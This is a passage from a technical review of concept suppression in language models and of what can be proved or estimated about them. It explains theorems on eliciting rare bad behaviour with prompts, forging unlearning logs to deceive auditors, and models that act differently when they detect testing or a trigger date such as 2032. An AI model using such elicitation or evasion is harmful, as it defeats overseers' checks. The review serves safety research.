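The measurements matched this formula but not the simple prediction about learning. The loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, yet training at ε = 1 produced an evil score of 63 out of 100, compared with 92 without steering. The score fell to 33 at ε = 2 and to 3 at ε = 9. Adding enough of the vector to cancel the push along v did not stop the model from learning the trait, presumably because the model could also learn it along other directions.

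A further test supports that explanation. Without steering, the researchers deleted the part of the gradient that points along v at every layer. After one pass through the data, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 in normal training. Goodfire's essay had described this failure, in which a model still learns a concept by another route when the gradient is projected. Forcing the same part of the gradient to push against the trait instead reduced the score to 0.5. Doing so for longer made the model's answers incoherent, so the technique is useful as a diagnostic but not as a training method.

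The results also limit the account of supplied concepts in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. If a prompt or a vector already explains part of the data, the loss on examples with the trait should fall. Inoculation prompts lowered it from 3.70 to 3.36 per token. The steering vector at ε = 2 protected the model even though it raised the loss to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same length did.

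In the one-parameter example, a coefficient above 1 overshoots and leaves the network with less of the trait than it had before training. When Grant and colleagues continued training a strongly evil model on more evil data, steering lowered its evil score by 61 points relative to ordinary training, while inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered it by 0.7. Single fixed prompts did somewhat better on a milder model.

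Supplying a concept permanently may have the opposite effect from blocking it. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) reports that when a feature is always available at a fixed place in the activations, training erodes the model's own encodings of it elsewhere. Preventative steering removes its vector at deployment, so a network that had come to depend on the vector would then lack the concept.

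## Theorems on what cannot be guaranteed

No general test can decide, for every computer program, whether a suppressed concept can still affect its answers. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953. Later theorems limit what a developer can guarantee about a model's response to prompts, the side effects of steering it, or the data it has forgotten. All of these theorems rest on assumptions that a particular model may not meet.

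### Deciding a property of every program

Rice's theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs an insult, but not properties of its code, such as its length. If some programs have a property the theorem covers and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI models. It shows that no verifier can decide, for every model, whether all its outputs are acceptable, even if developers already have a function that correctly judges whether any given output is acceptable for its input. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had made a similar argument about deciding whether a program would harm people.

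The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it for all programs. For any program and input, one can build a model that first runs the program on that input and then gives an unacceptable answer. This model misbehaves only if the program stops, because otherwise it never answers. A verifier that could tell whether any such model ever misbehaves would therefore solve the halting problem.

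The theorem rules out a verifier that is right about every program, but not one that is right about many programs and returns "unknown" for the rest.

### One network with a bounded input

A trained language model is much simpler than an arbitrary program. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it always stops if the developer limits the length of prompts and answers. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and a developer could in principle run the judge on each one. Melo and colleagues call this case "decidable, though intractable".

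With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699.

There are about 4 × 10^37 prompts that are eight tokens long. A machine that had checked 10^18 prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have checked about 4 × 10^35 by now, or about 1% of them.

A network made only of ReLU units computes a linear function within each region of its input space, so Melo and colleagues suggest checking regions instead of individual inputs, which lets one proof cover many inputs. But n units can have up to 2^n on-off patterns, and a language model's attention heads are not piecewise linear.

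Developers test models on only a sample of prompts. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible models behave identically on every tested prompt but differently elsewhere, the developer cannot tell from the tests which one they have. The theorem nearly restates its assumption, but that assumption is realistic for a model that can recognise signs of being tested. The theorem covers only behavioural evidence, so evidence from inside the model might still distinguish the two.

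Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that a single finite system can be checked but argues that this helps little. Checking some specifications is as hard as the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, a class that includes chess-like games on boards of any size. There is also no algorithm that can certify a property across all possible finite systems. The first result concerns the worst specification and the second concerns the whole family of systems, so a developer with one network and one specification may face an easier problem.

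Gumbau Mezquita replies that an advanced system may rewrite itself into any other, and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will stay safe after its next change. The theorem he relies on does not imply this, and his own example contradicts it. In that example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change turns it into a program that answers only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "it will not stay safe" is correct. For other kinds of change the question is undecidable, for instance if the new program gives its safe answer only after some other computation has finished. Even then, a developer who trains new weights can hold them back until someone has checked them.

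### Systems built to be checkable

Melo and colleagues recommend making systems safe by construction, starting with a few components proved to have a property and combining them only through operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody needs to decide afterwards whether an arbitrary model has it.

The simplest design filters the model's outputs. A judge checks each one, and if it rejects an output, the system returns a fixed answer that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees acceptable outputs from any model that always stops, but it requires extra computation and loses some of the model's answers.

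The guarantee is only as good as the judge. A judge that checks whether a confidence score lies between 0 and 1 is trivial, but nobody has a comparable function for flattery or harm. With a probe as the judge, the developer can guarantee that every released answer scores below the probe's threshold. However, in the experiments that used detectors as rewards, repetitive moralising passages also scored as harmless. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

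### Behaviour that a prompt can bring out

Training often makes an unwanted behaviour rare without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions some prompt will bring it back. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component with a small weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. A score from −1 to +1 rates the behaviour shown in each sentence. The theorem needs two conditions:

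- After any prompt whatsoever, the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
- Text written by P₋ is recognisable. On average, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by a factor whose logarithm exceeds β, however much text came before.

Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of about

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε.

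The proof treats a prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. By Bayes' rule, n sentences typical of P₋ multiply the odds of P₋ by roughly e^(βn). If α is one in a million and β is 5, three such sentences raise the odds from one in a million to about 3 to 1. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would lengthen the required prompt by only log(1,000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences.

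Other common protections also lengthen the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior, but they don't rule out such behavior. A fixed instruction to behave well lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's own length, and choosing the best of n answers adds (log n)/β sentences. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to supply more text.

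Wolf, Avnery and colleagues tested this account on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. They estimated from this copy that the chat model's behaviour should change after about three sentences, and it did change at about that length. They also estimated that β was five times smaller before alignment training. They conjecture that this training may make a behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

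The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of harmful behaviour. If a model gave a harmful answer 1% of the time, independently of everything in the prompt, no prompt could raise that rate. The model would have no fixed share of P₋ that stays harmful indefinitely, because the probability of n harmful answers in a row is 0.01^n. Only experiments can show whether a real model is more like this one or the mixture. Inoculated behaviour returns under prompts that resemble the training prompt, which fits the mixture, but the experiments that found this did not test the theorem's conditions.

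The theorem also covers only a model with fixed weights and no other safeguard, such as an output filter. A limit on prompt length can exclude the prompts the theorem describes. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues point to intervening on activations during use as a way around the result.

### The cost of steering a model while it runs

Several of the same researchers analysed that alternative. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, study a model whose activations receive a concept vector of strength r each time someone uses it. Their first theorem is a lower bound on the average behaviour score B, which again runs from −1 to +1:

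B(r) ≥ tanh(m·r + artanh B₀).

Here B₀ is the score without steering, and m measures how cleanly the vector separates good answers from bad ones at the last layer. The proof assumes that the vector separates them for the question being asked. The vector then raises the score of every good answer relative to every bad one, so the log odds of a good answer rise at least in proportion to r.

The second theorem is an upper bound on usefulness, defined as the probability H of a correct answer to an unrelated question:

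H(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · a · (1 + k²r²/2)].

P₀ is that probability without steering, k measures how much the vector disturbs unrelated answers, and a (at most 1) reflects how tight the bound is. The assumption is that the vector acts as random noise on these answers. The noise raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers those of others, so the effects proportional to r cancel. The exponential that turns scores into probabilities still leaves the wrong answers with a net gain proportional to r². For example, the average of e^0.1 and e^−0.1 is 1.005. Because the noise is random, the bound holds only with a stated probability of 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of tokens that carry most of the probability. For T = 10, this is 80%.

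The table applies both formulas to invented values: B₀ = −0.5, m = 1, P₀ = 0.9, k = 0.5 and a = 1.

| Strength r | Behaviour score, at least | Probability of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Wolf, Wies and colleagues conclude that weak steering is efficient because alignment grows linearly and usefulness falls only quadratically. Their theorems support the claim about alignment but not the one about usefulness, because an upper bound on usefulness can show that strong steering must do damage but not that weak steering does little. The bound is also loose in practice, with a ≤ 0.5 in their results. For the values in the table, a = 0.5 would keep the bound above 0.9 until r reaches about 2.8, so it would not establish any loss below that.

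The case for weak steering therefore rests on their experiments. They steered Llama 2 13B towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version of the model towards harmful and racist ones. The behaviour scores followed the tanh curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse their sign. At that strength, the probability of correct answers on MMLU had fallen only moderately. Scores on MMLU and a programming test fell roughly as a parabola as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. The fit was less good in detail, as the curves implied values of m between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurement at the last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4.

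Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, follow individual tokens instead of whole answers. They assume a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, in which each concept is a separate set of tokens. Steering along the difference of means then changes the probability of token z to

p_r(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(r·M(z)),

where M(z) measures how much more likely the token is in texts with the concept than in texts without it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 and M values of 2, 1 and −1. As r goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 4, the second token's probability goes from 9% to 38%, 50% and 14%, because the first token eventually overtakes it. Most tokens rise and fall in this way. Very strong steering therefore leaves the model repeating the few tokens most typical of the concept, which a score that only separates good answers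 from bad ones can miss. The best strength also varies with the prompt. Tests on eleven language models agreed with the predictions.

Both analyses cover steering a model while it is in use. Preventative steering removes its vector before deployment, so neither formula describes the finished model. Wolf, Wies and colleagues also doubt that their noise assumption holds for fine-tuning, which makes many small changes and can preserve other abilities.

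### Proving that a model has forgotten data

Some developers need to show that a model no longer depends on particular training data, for example because a person has withdrawn consent. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither the final weights nor a training log listing the weights and the batch of examples at every step can prove this, because other data could have produced the same weights.

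In a model with one weight w, where each data point x contributes a gradient of w − x, the batches {1, 3} and {2, 2} both give an average gradient of w − 2, and therefore the same next weight. If someone asks the owner to remove the point 3, the owner can keep the model unchanged and hand over a log that lists {2, 2}. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

They prove that forging is possible in general when training averages over large batches. The average gradient of b randomly drawn examples differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most

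σ²/(bε²),

where σ² is the variance for single examples. At σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 1%. Two batches with no example in common then almost always give nearly the same update. As b grows, the probability of finding a replacement for every step approaches 1 for any tolerance above zero. The proof lets the owner choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data. In a test on a small classifier of handwritten digits, forged steps with batches of 1,000 examples were off by only about 10⁻⁶.

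Whether an auditor would accept that error depends on how much honest recomputation varies. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) repeated training steps on the same and on different hardware. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and 100 times in a less precise one. Replacing one example in a hundred sometimes reduced the errors to the honest level, but not consistently throughout training. Honest recomputation differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics chip and by up to 10⁻⁶ on another, so a tight threshold could reject an honest log. But the tolerance of 10⁻³ that *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) cites as practical would let many forgeries through.

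*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) calculates how rare suitable replacements are. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the data points whose gradient lies within ε of the target occupy a volume proportional to ε. For more general models, the volume shrinks faster as ε decreases, under some regularity assumptions. Dixit, Hui and Saab infer that a forger would need unusual data, which an auditor could notice. The small volume makes an accidental match unlikely, but a forger searches for one deliberately, so the auditor must know what ordinary data look like. These results suggest that forging is harder in practice, but they don't overturn the theorem.

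Thudi and colleagues conclude that a model owner can prove only that they ran a particular procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit it. They say this applies even to certified unlearning, because its mathematical guarantees hold only if the owner ran the certified algorithm. *zkUnlearner* (2025) builds on this idea with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation was correct without revealing its data, and adds defences against two known forging methods.

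The theorem concerns the origin of the weights, not the model's abilities. A proof that a model never trained on certain texts would not show that it lacks the concept in them, since it may have learned the concept from other data. For a developer worried about a model's knowledge of cyberattacks, its present abilities matter more than its training history, and the weights do contain evidence of those abilities. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that a model can pass several output-based tests of forgetting while the computation behind the original knowledge remains intact, and proposes auditing intermediate activations instead. Ordinary updates also change activations, so such an audit has to separate changes tied to the forgotten data from other changes.

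## Proofs and estimates for particular models, and designs for safety guarantees

The theorems on what cannot be guaranteed concern every program, every prompt or every possible training history. A developer usually needs a narrower statement about one finished model on a specified set of inputs. The easiest way to get one is to count failures, while the most ambitious guarantees would cover everything an AI system does in the world.

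### Counting failures

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random, and the model flatters the user in none of its answers. If the true rate of flattery were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to 0.16%.

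The calculation works for a model of any size and doesn't require access to its activations, but the trials must be independent and the prompts must come from the distribution that the claim is about. If deployment makes some prompts up to ten times as common as they were in the test, a bound of 0.1% rises to 1%. If users search for prompts that cause the failure, no fixed factor can correct the bound. The 0.1% bound also rises, to 0.14%, if the judge misses 30% of flattering answers.

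Developers who tune a concept penalty routinely choose among several models, which also invalidates the bound, though less obviously. Suppose they train 20 versions with different penalty weights, and every version flatters in 0.1% of its answers. If each version has a 5% chance of passing the test without a failure, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developers need about 6,000 prompts per version to keep 95% confidence in whichever one they pick.

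A failure rate of 0.1% still means a million failures in a billion answers. To show by counting alone that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need three billion trials without a failure. Importance sampling needs far fewer. The developer samples from an altered model that fails often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model fails in 10% of its answers, and the original was 10⁸ times less likely to write each failing answer, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹. A thousand samples are enough to estimate this rate to within about 10%.

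Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, obtain the altered model by training the original to make the rare event more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original's probabilities. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, in models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. For the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with the training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

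An estimate like this is not an upper bound. If half of the failure probability lies in kinds of answer that the altered model never writes, the estimate will be half the true rate, and a developer could not detect the error from the sample. The method also covers only one fixed prompt at a time, and it needs an exact test for the event and a smooth signal to guide training towards it. Checking for a token is easy, but checking for flattery would require a detector, which makes errors.

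### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning compares a model with one that never saw certain data. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a model retrained from scratch without the data. Both are random because the procedures add noise. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set T of possible models,

P[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[R ∈ T] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. T can stand for any test that someone might run on the finished model. If a test wrongly accuses 5% of retrained models of having seen the data, then at ε = 0.5 and a tiny δ it can accuse at most 8.2% of unlearned ones. At ε = 3 the limit is about 95%, so the certificate says almost nothing about this test.

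The proof is simplest for convex losses, such as that of a linear classifier, with a regularisation term (λ/2)‖w‖² that discourages large weights. Such a loss has a single minimum. If no example's gradient is longer than L, removing m of the n examples moves the minimum by at most

2mL / (λn).

With L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, removing one example changes the weights by at most 0.002. Adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02 to every weight hides this change at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Removing 1,000 examples raises the limit on the change to 2 and the noise needed to about 19 per weight. In a model with 10,000 weights, the noise vector then has a length of about 1,900, while regularisation keeps the weight vector no longer than 100. The certificate is therefore practical for removing one person's record, but removing a concept taught by a thousand examples would take enough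 noise to ruin the model.

Deep networks have many minima, so no such limit on the move exists. Earlier methods for them assumed that the loss is smooth, meaning that the rate at which its gradient changes is bounded by a constant. They needed that constant to set the noise, but it is hard to compute for a modern network. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) removes the assumption by clipping. Shrinking the weights to a length of at most C₀ puts any two models within 2C₀ of each other, whatever data trained them. Noisy fine-tuning on the remaining data, with further clipping, then hides the difference. One version needs only ln(1.25/δ) steps, or about 12 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

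This proof holds for any architecture, but it assumes the weights could contain any amount of the unwanted data. The amount of noise therefore depends on the size of the weights rather than on the data's influence, and fine-tuning has to rebuild whatever the noise destroys. For a language model with billions of weights, this could take almost as much compute as training it again.

*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) analyses a method that developers already use, raising the loss on the unwanted example. In a small network trained for long enough, the weights are approximately a weighted sum of one gradient per training example, so a single step of the right size can subtract one example's contribution. The proof requires the examples to be vectors of similar length that are nearly perpendicular to one another, and sentences that share a topic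 or a tone are not nearly perpendicular.

Of these results, the closest to concept suppression is about removing the effects of a feature. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, describes work that shuffles a chosen feature across the training examples and then fine-tunes on the changed data. A program can do this when the feature is a column in a table, such as the gender of job applicants. Flattery isn't recorded separately from the text of an answer, so making a version of each answer that differs only in flattery would need some way to judge flattery.

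### Proofs that use the mechanism

It is possible to prove something about a network's behaviour on every input without running the network on all of them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much shorter such a proof can be when it uses an understanding of how the network works. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models), each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

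Their proofs have two parts. A theorem, proved once, shows that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design. The researchers then run the program on one model's weights, and the result is a proved lower bound on that model's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The simplest program tries all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. Each number added to the list would multiply the number of inputs by 64. To reduce the computation, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. A number five below the largest gets about 1/480 of the largest number's weight.

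One shortcut uses only the network's structure. If the model answers correctly on simplified lists such as (12, 40, 12, 20) and (7, 40, 7, 20), it must also be correct on (12, 40, 7, 20), so the program needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. A shorter proof also uses the model's mechanism. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst about them, and replaces the table of attention scores with a simple rule that larger numbers get more attention.

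| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for parts that vary together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| A cruder approximation of one component | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five points lower. The bottom three rows all hold for models that are right 99.92% of the time, but the last is useless.

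The correction matters because a short proof has to treat parts of the network separately. Suppose one part adds 0 to a score when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only a total of at least 0, because it combines the odd case for one part with the even case for the other.

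The same effect was the main obstacle. After the researchers had accounted for the understood part of each matrix, small errors without visible structure remained. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof without information about the signs must allow for 1. When the researchers approximated each factor of the attention computation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel. If so, that would be a serious problem for networks with dozens of layers.

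Later work has used the method mostly to grade explanations. *Compact Proofs* found tighter bounds in models where the simple attention rule was more accurate, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats a short proof with a tight bound as evidence that an explanation is both accurate and simple. This use is sound, but it does not certify a chatbot. The original task also differs from a chatbot's in having an exact definition of a correct answer and a uniform distribution over inputs.

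### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case reasoning with estimates of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their work, has built its research programme on that idea. It aims to predict a network's average behaviour by analysing the weights, more accurately than running the network on random inputs would with the same compute. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing it on present-day inputs would never reveal the change.

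Using a model's structure could make rare events easier to estimate than sampling alone. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold together, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it. But if one hidden cue triggers all three conditions, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The method therefore depends on a correct explanation of how the conditions relate. This explanation could be as long as the list of weights, and ARC expects an algorithm to use it rather than people to read it.

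Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found the true probabilities with 4.3 billion model runs and allowed each method only 65,536. One method used importance sampling, which requires searching for inputs that produce the token. Another split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second, which gave 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones.

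Searching for triggering inputs and using artificial activations both beat plain sampling, and the search did better. Wu and Hilton remained interested in artificial activations because a search fails if the triggering input is hard to find. But uncorrelated parts of an activation need not be independent, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that treating them as independent leads to overestimates. It also reports that the search often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no triggering input. The paper instead breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. A probability of 10⁻⁹ could be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten, which is easy to measure.

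ARC's strongest result concerns networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pass a description of the activations through the network instead of individual inputs. The description starts with averages and covariances, and more accurate versions add higher-order statistics that measure departures from a normal distribution. For a single ReLU unit whose input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a formula gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, while an estimate from 10,000 samples has an error of about 0.006.

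For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, one version of the method provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², n times as long. The theorem assumes polynomial units and averages the error over random choices of the weights, so it does not bound the error for any particular network. In tests with ReLU units, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that these versions were often slower than sampling in practice, because nobody had optimised them for the hardware. The advantage in arithmetic was larger for rare events. Using as much arithmetic as N samples, the method sometimes estimated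 probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

The method is less accurate for deeper networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture an error proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers and K is the highest order of statistic they track. At K = 2, increasing L from 4 to 32 would multiply the error by 64. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods, and the final phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

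Training is the larger difficulty, because it builds specific high-order structure that an approximation starting from normal distributions misses. ARC wants a second algorithm to follow the training and record which structure matters, and has made partial progress on networks in which only the last layer learns. Much work remains even on tiny networks. ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

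In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that every network's behaviour has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation takes few more resources than training the network. At present nobody can look at the weights of GPT-5.6 and predict how often it will solve randomly generated mathematics problems. If the programme fails, Christiano thinks there is a good chance of knowing within a year.

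*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a problem that would remain even if explanations became practical to compute. An explanation of limited length has to cover a model's scheming, which barely affects its training performance, while leaving out countless other details with similarly little effect. The critic sees no rule for making this selection. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation had much clearer and bolder answers in 2026 than a year earlier. The objection applies directly to concept suppression, since a well-suppressed concept also has almost no effect on training performance.

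### Guaranteed safe AI

All the methods so far describe a network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes guarantees about an AI system's effects on its surroundings. These need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes. A verifier then produces a proof, a probability bound or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

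For an AI system that balances a power grid, the world model would contain equations for supply, demand and faults, and the specification might allow a one-in-a-million chance of a blackout each year. A network trained to ignore some concept could be one component, but the guarantee would apply to the system's actions and would not require the concept to be absent.

Much of the difficulty lies in the world model. The probability of harm is at most the verified bound plus the probability that the world model is wrong in some way that matters. If the verifier proves a bound of one in a million and the chance of a relevant error is 1%, the total is about 1%. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

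Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model need not be complete. Researchers can deliberately build it to overstate what might go wrong, and a verifier can work with several models at once. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to learned models whose simplification error researchers can measure, which would at least quantify the second term. Monitoring during use can also check whether observations still fit the model. These replies work best for systems with known physics. They are harder to apply to a chatbot, because its environment includes the beliefs and reactions of the people it talks to, which no one has equations for.

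Verification also takes a lot of computation when the system contains a neural network. One response is to search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller multiplies a deviation x by 0.9 at every step. Then x² falls by 19% each time, which proves that the deviation never grows, however long the system runs. For complicated systems, developers can train a second network whose output replaces x², and check that this output always falls.

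The best-known attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper, a verified system that every action must pass through, and so to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only this way. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) stopped a call for a dedicated machine learning team because it expected many of the capabilities it wanted to arrive anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

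ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a blunter reason for the change. The plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this proved false. ARIA dropped the next phase of its projects on physical systems such as energy grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and it ends in 2027. It now includes eight projects, funded by ARIA with £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct, including code on millions of Android devices. This work is useful and has a clear measure of success, but it verifies only what AI systems build, so how to verify the systems themselves remains an open question.

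### Proofs that AI systems write

AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks step by step, which reduces part of the work. The checker is a small program, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author. An AI system can try thousands of approaches where Gross and colleagues tried 102, and it can search for certificates. But proving a model's accuracy by trying every input still takes 2⁴⁷ operations in the four-number task, even if an AI system writes the proof. Reducing that computation requires a better explanation of the network, which an AI system may well find unless the remaining errors have no structure to explain.

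As proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the main difficulty. Ammann's thesis notes that as checking scales up, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, which people have to audit. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If the assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, and the checker will accept the proof.

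A specification can also be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that ignores all objections satisfies the rule that it must never abandon a correct answer. The OLMo sycophancy measure has the same gap. We could add that the model must accept valid corrections, but then we would have to define a valid correction, which in general requires knowing the right answer to every question. The proof for the four-number task was possible largely because the definition of a correct output fits on one line.

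### Three statements about a suppressed concept

Theorems about erasing a concept from a representation give limits on what can be recovered from the activations at one layer. But a developer who has trained a model not to flatter may want to make claims about its answers, its internal reliance on flattery, or its training.

A developer can already establish a guarantee about a model's answers such as "For prompts drawn from distribution D, a judge J finds flattery in at most 0.1% of the model's answers, with 95% confidence." This takes about 3,000 independent tests in which J finds no flattery. The guarantee does not cover prompts outside D, including those that users design to bring flattery back. The judge's error rate is also unknown on the kinds of answer that training produces, such as flattery in a style the judge has never seen.

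**On its reliance.** "For every input in a set X, moving the activation z at a given layer by up to a along the flattery direction v changes the output score s by at most κ":

|s(z + t·v) − s(z)| ≤ κ whenever |t| ≤ a.

For a final layer with weights w, the change is exactly |t|·|w·v|, so a successful reliance penalty makes κ zero. For an earlier layer, the proof must track the change through every later layer. If each of 30 layers can amplify a difference by a factor of 1.5, the worst-case amplification is about 190,000, which makes the bound useless even if the real effect is tiny. A useful bound would need a mechanistic explanation of a kind that exists only for very small transformers. It would also need evidence that v is the only direction along which the model represents flattery, because if the model re-encoded flattery along another direction, the bound would still hold and the model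 would still flatter.

**On its training.** "The model is statistically close to one trained on data in which flattery carried no information." With M for the actual model and M₀ for the hypothetical one, this means that for every set T of models,

P[M ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · P[M₀ ∈ T] + δ,

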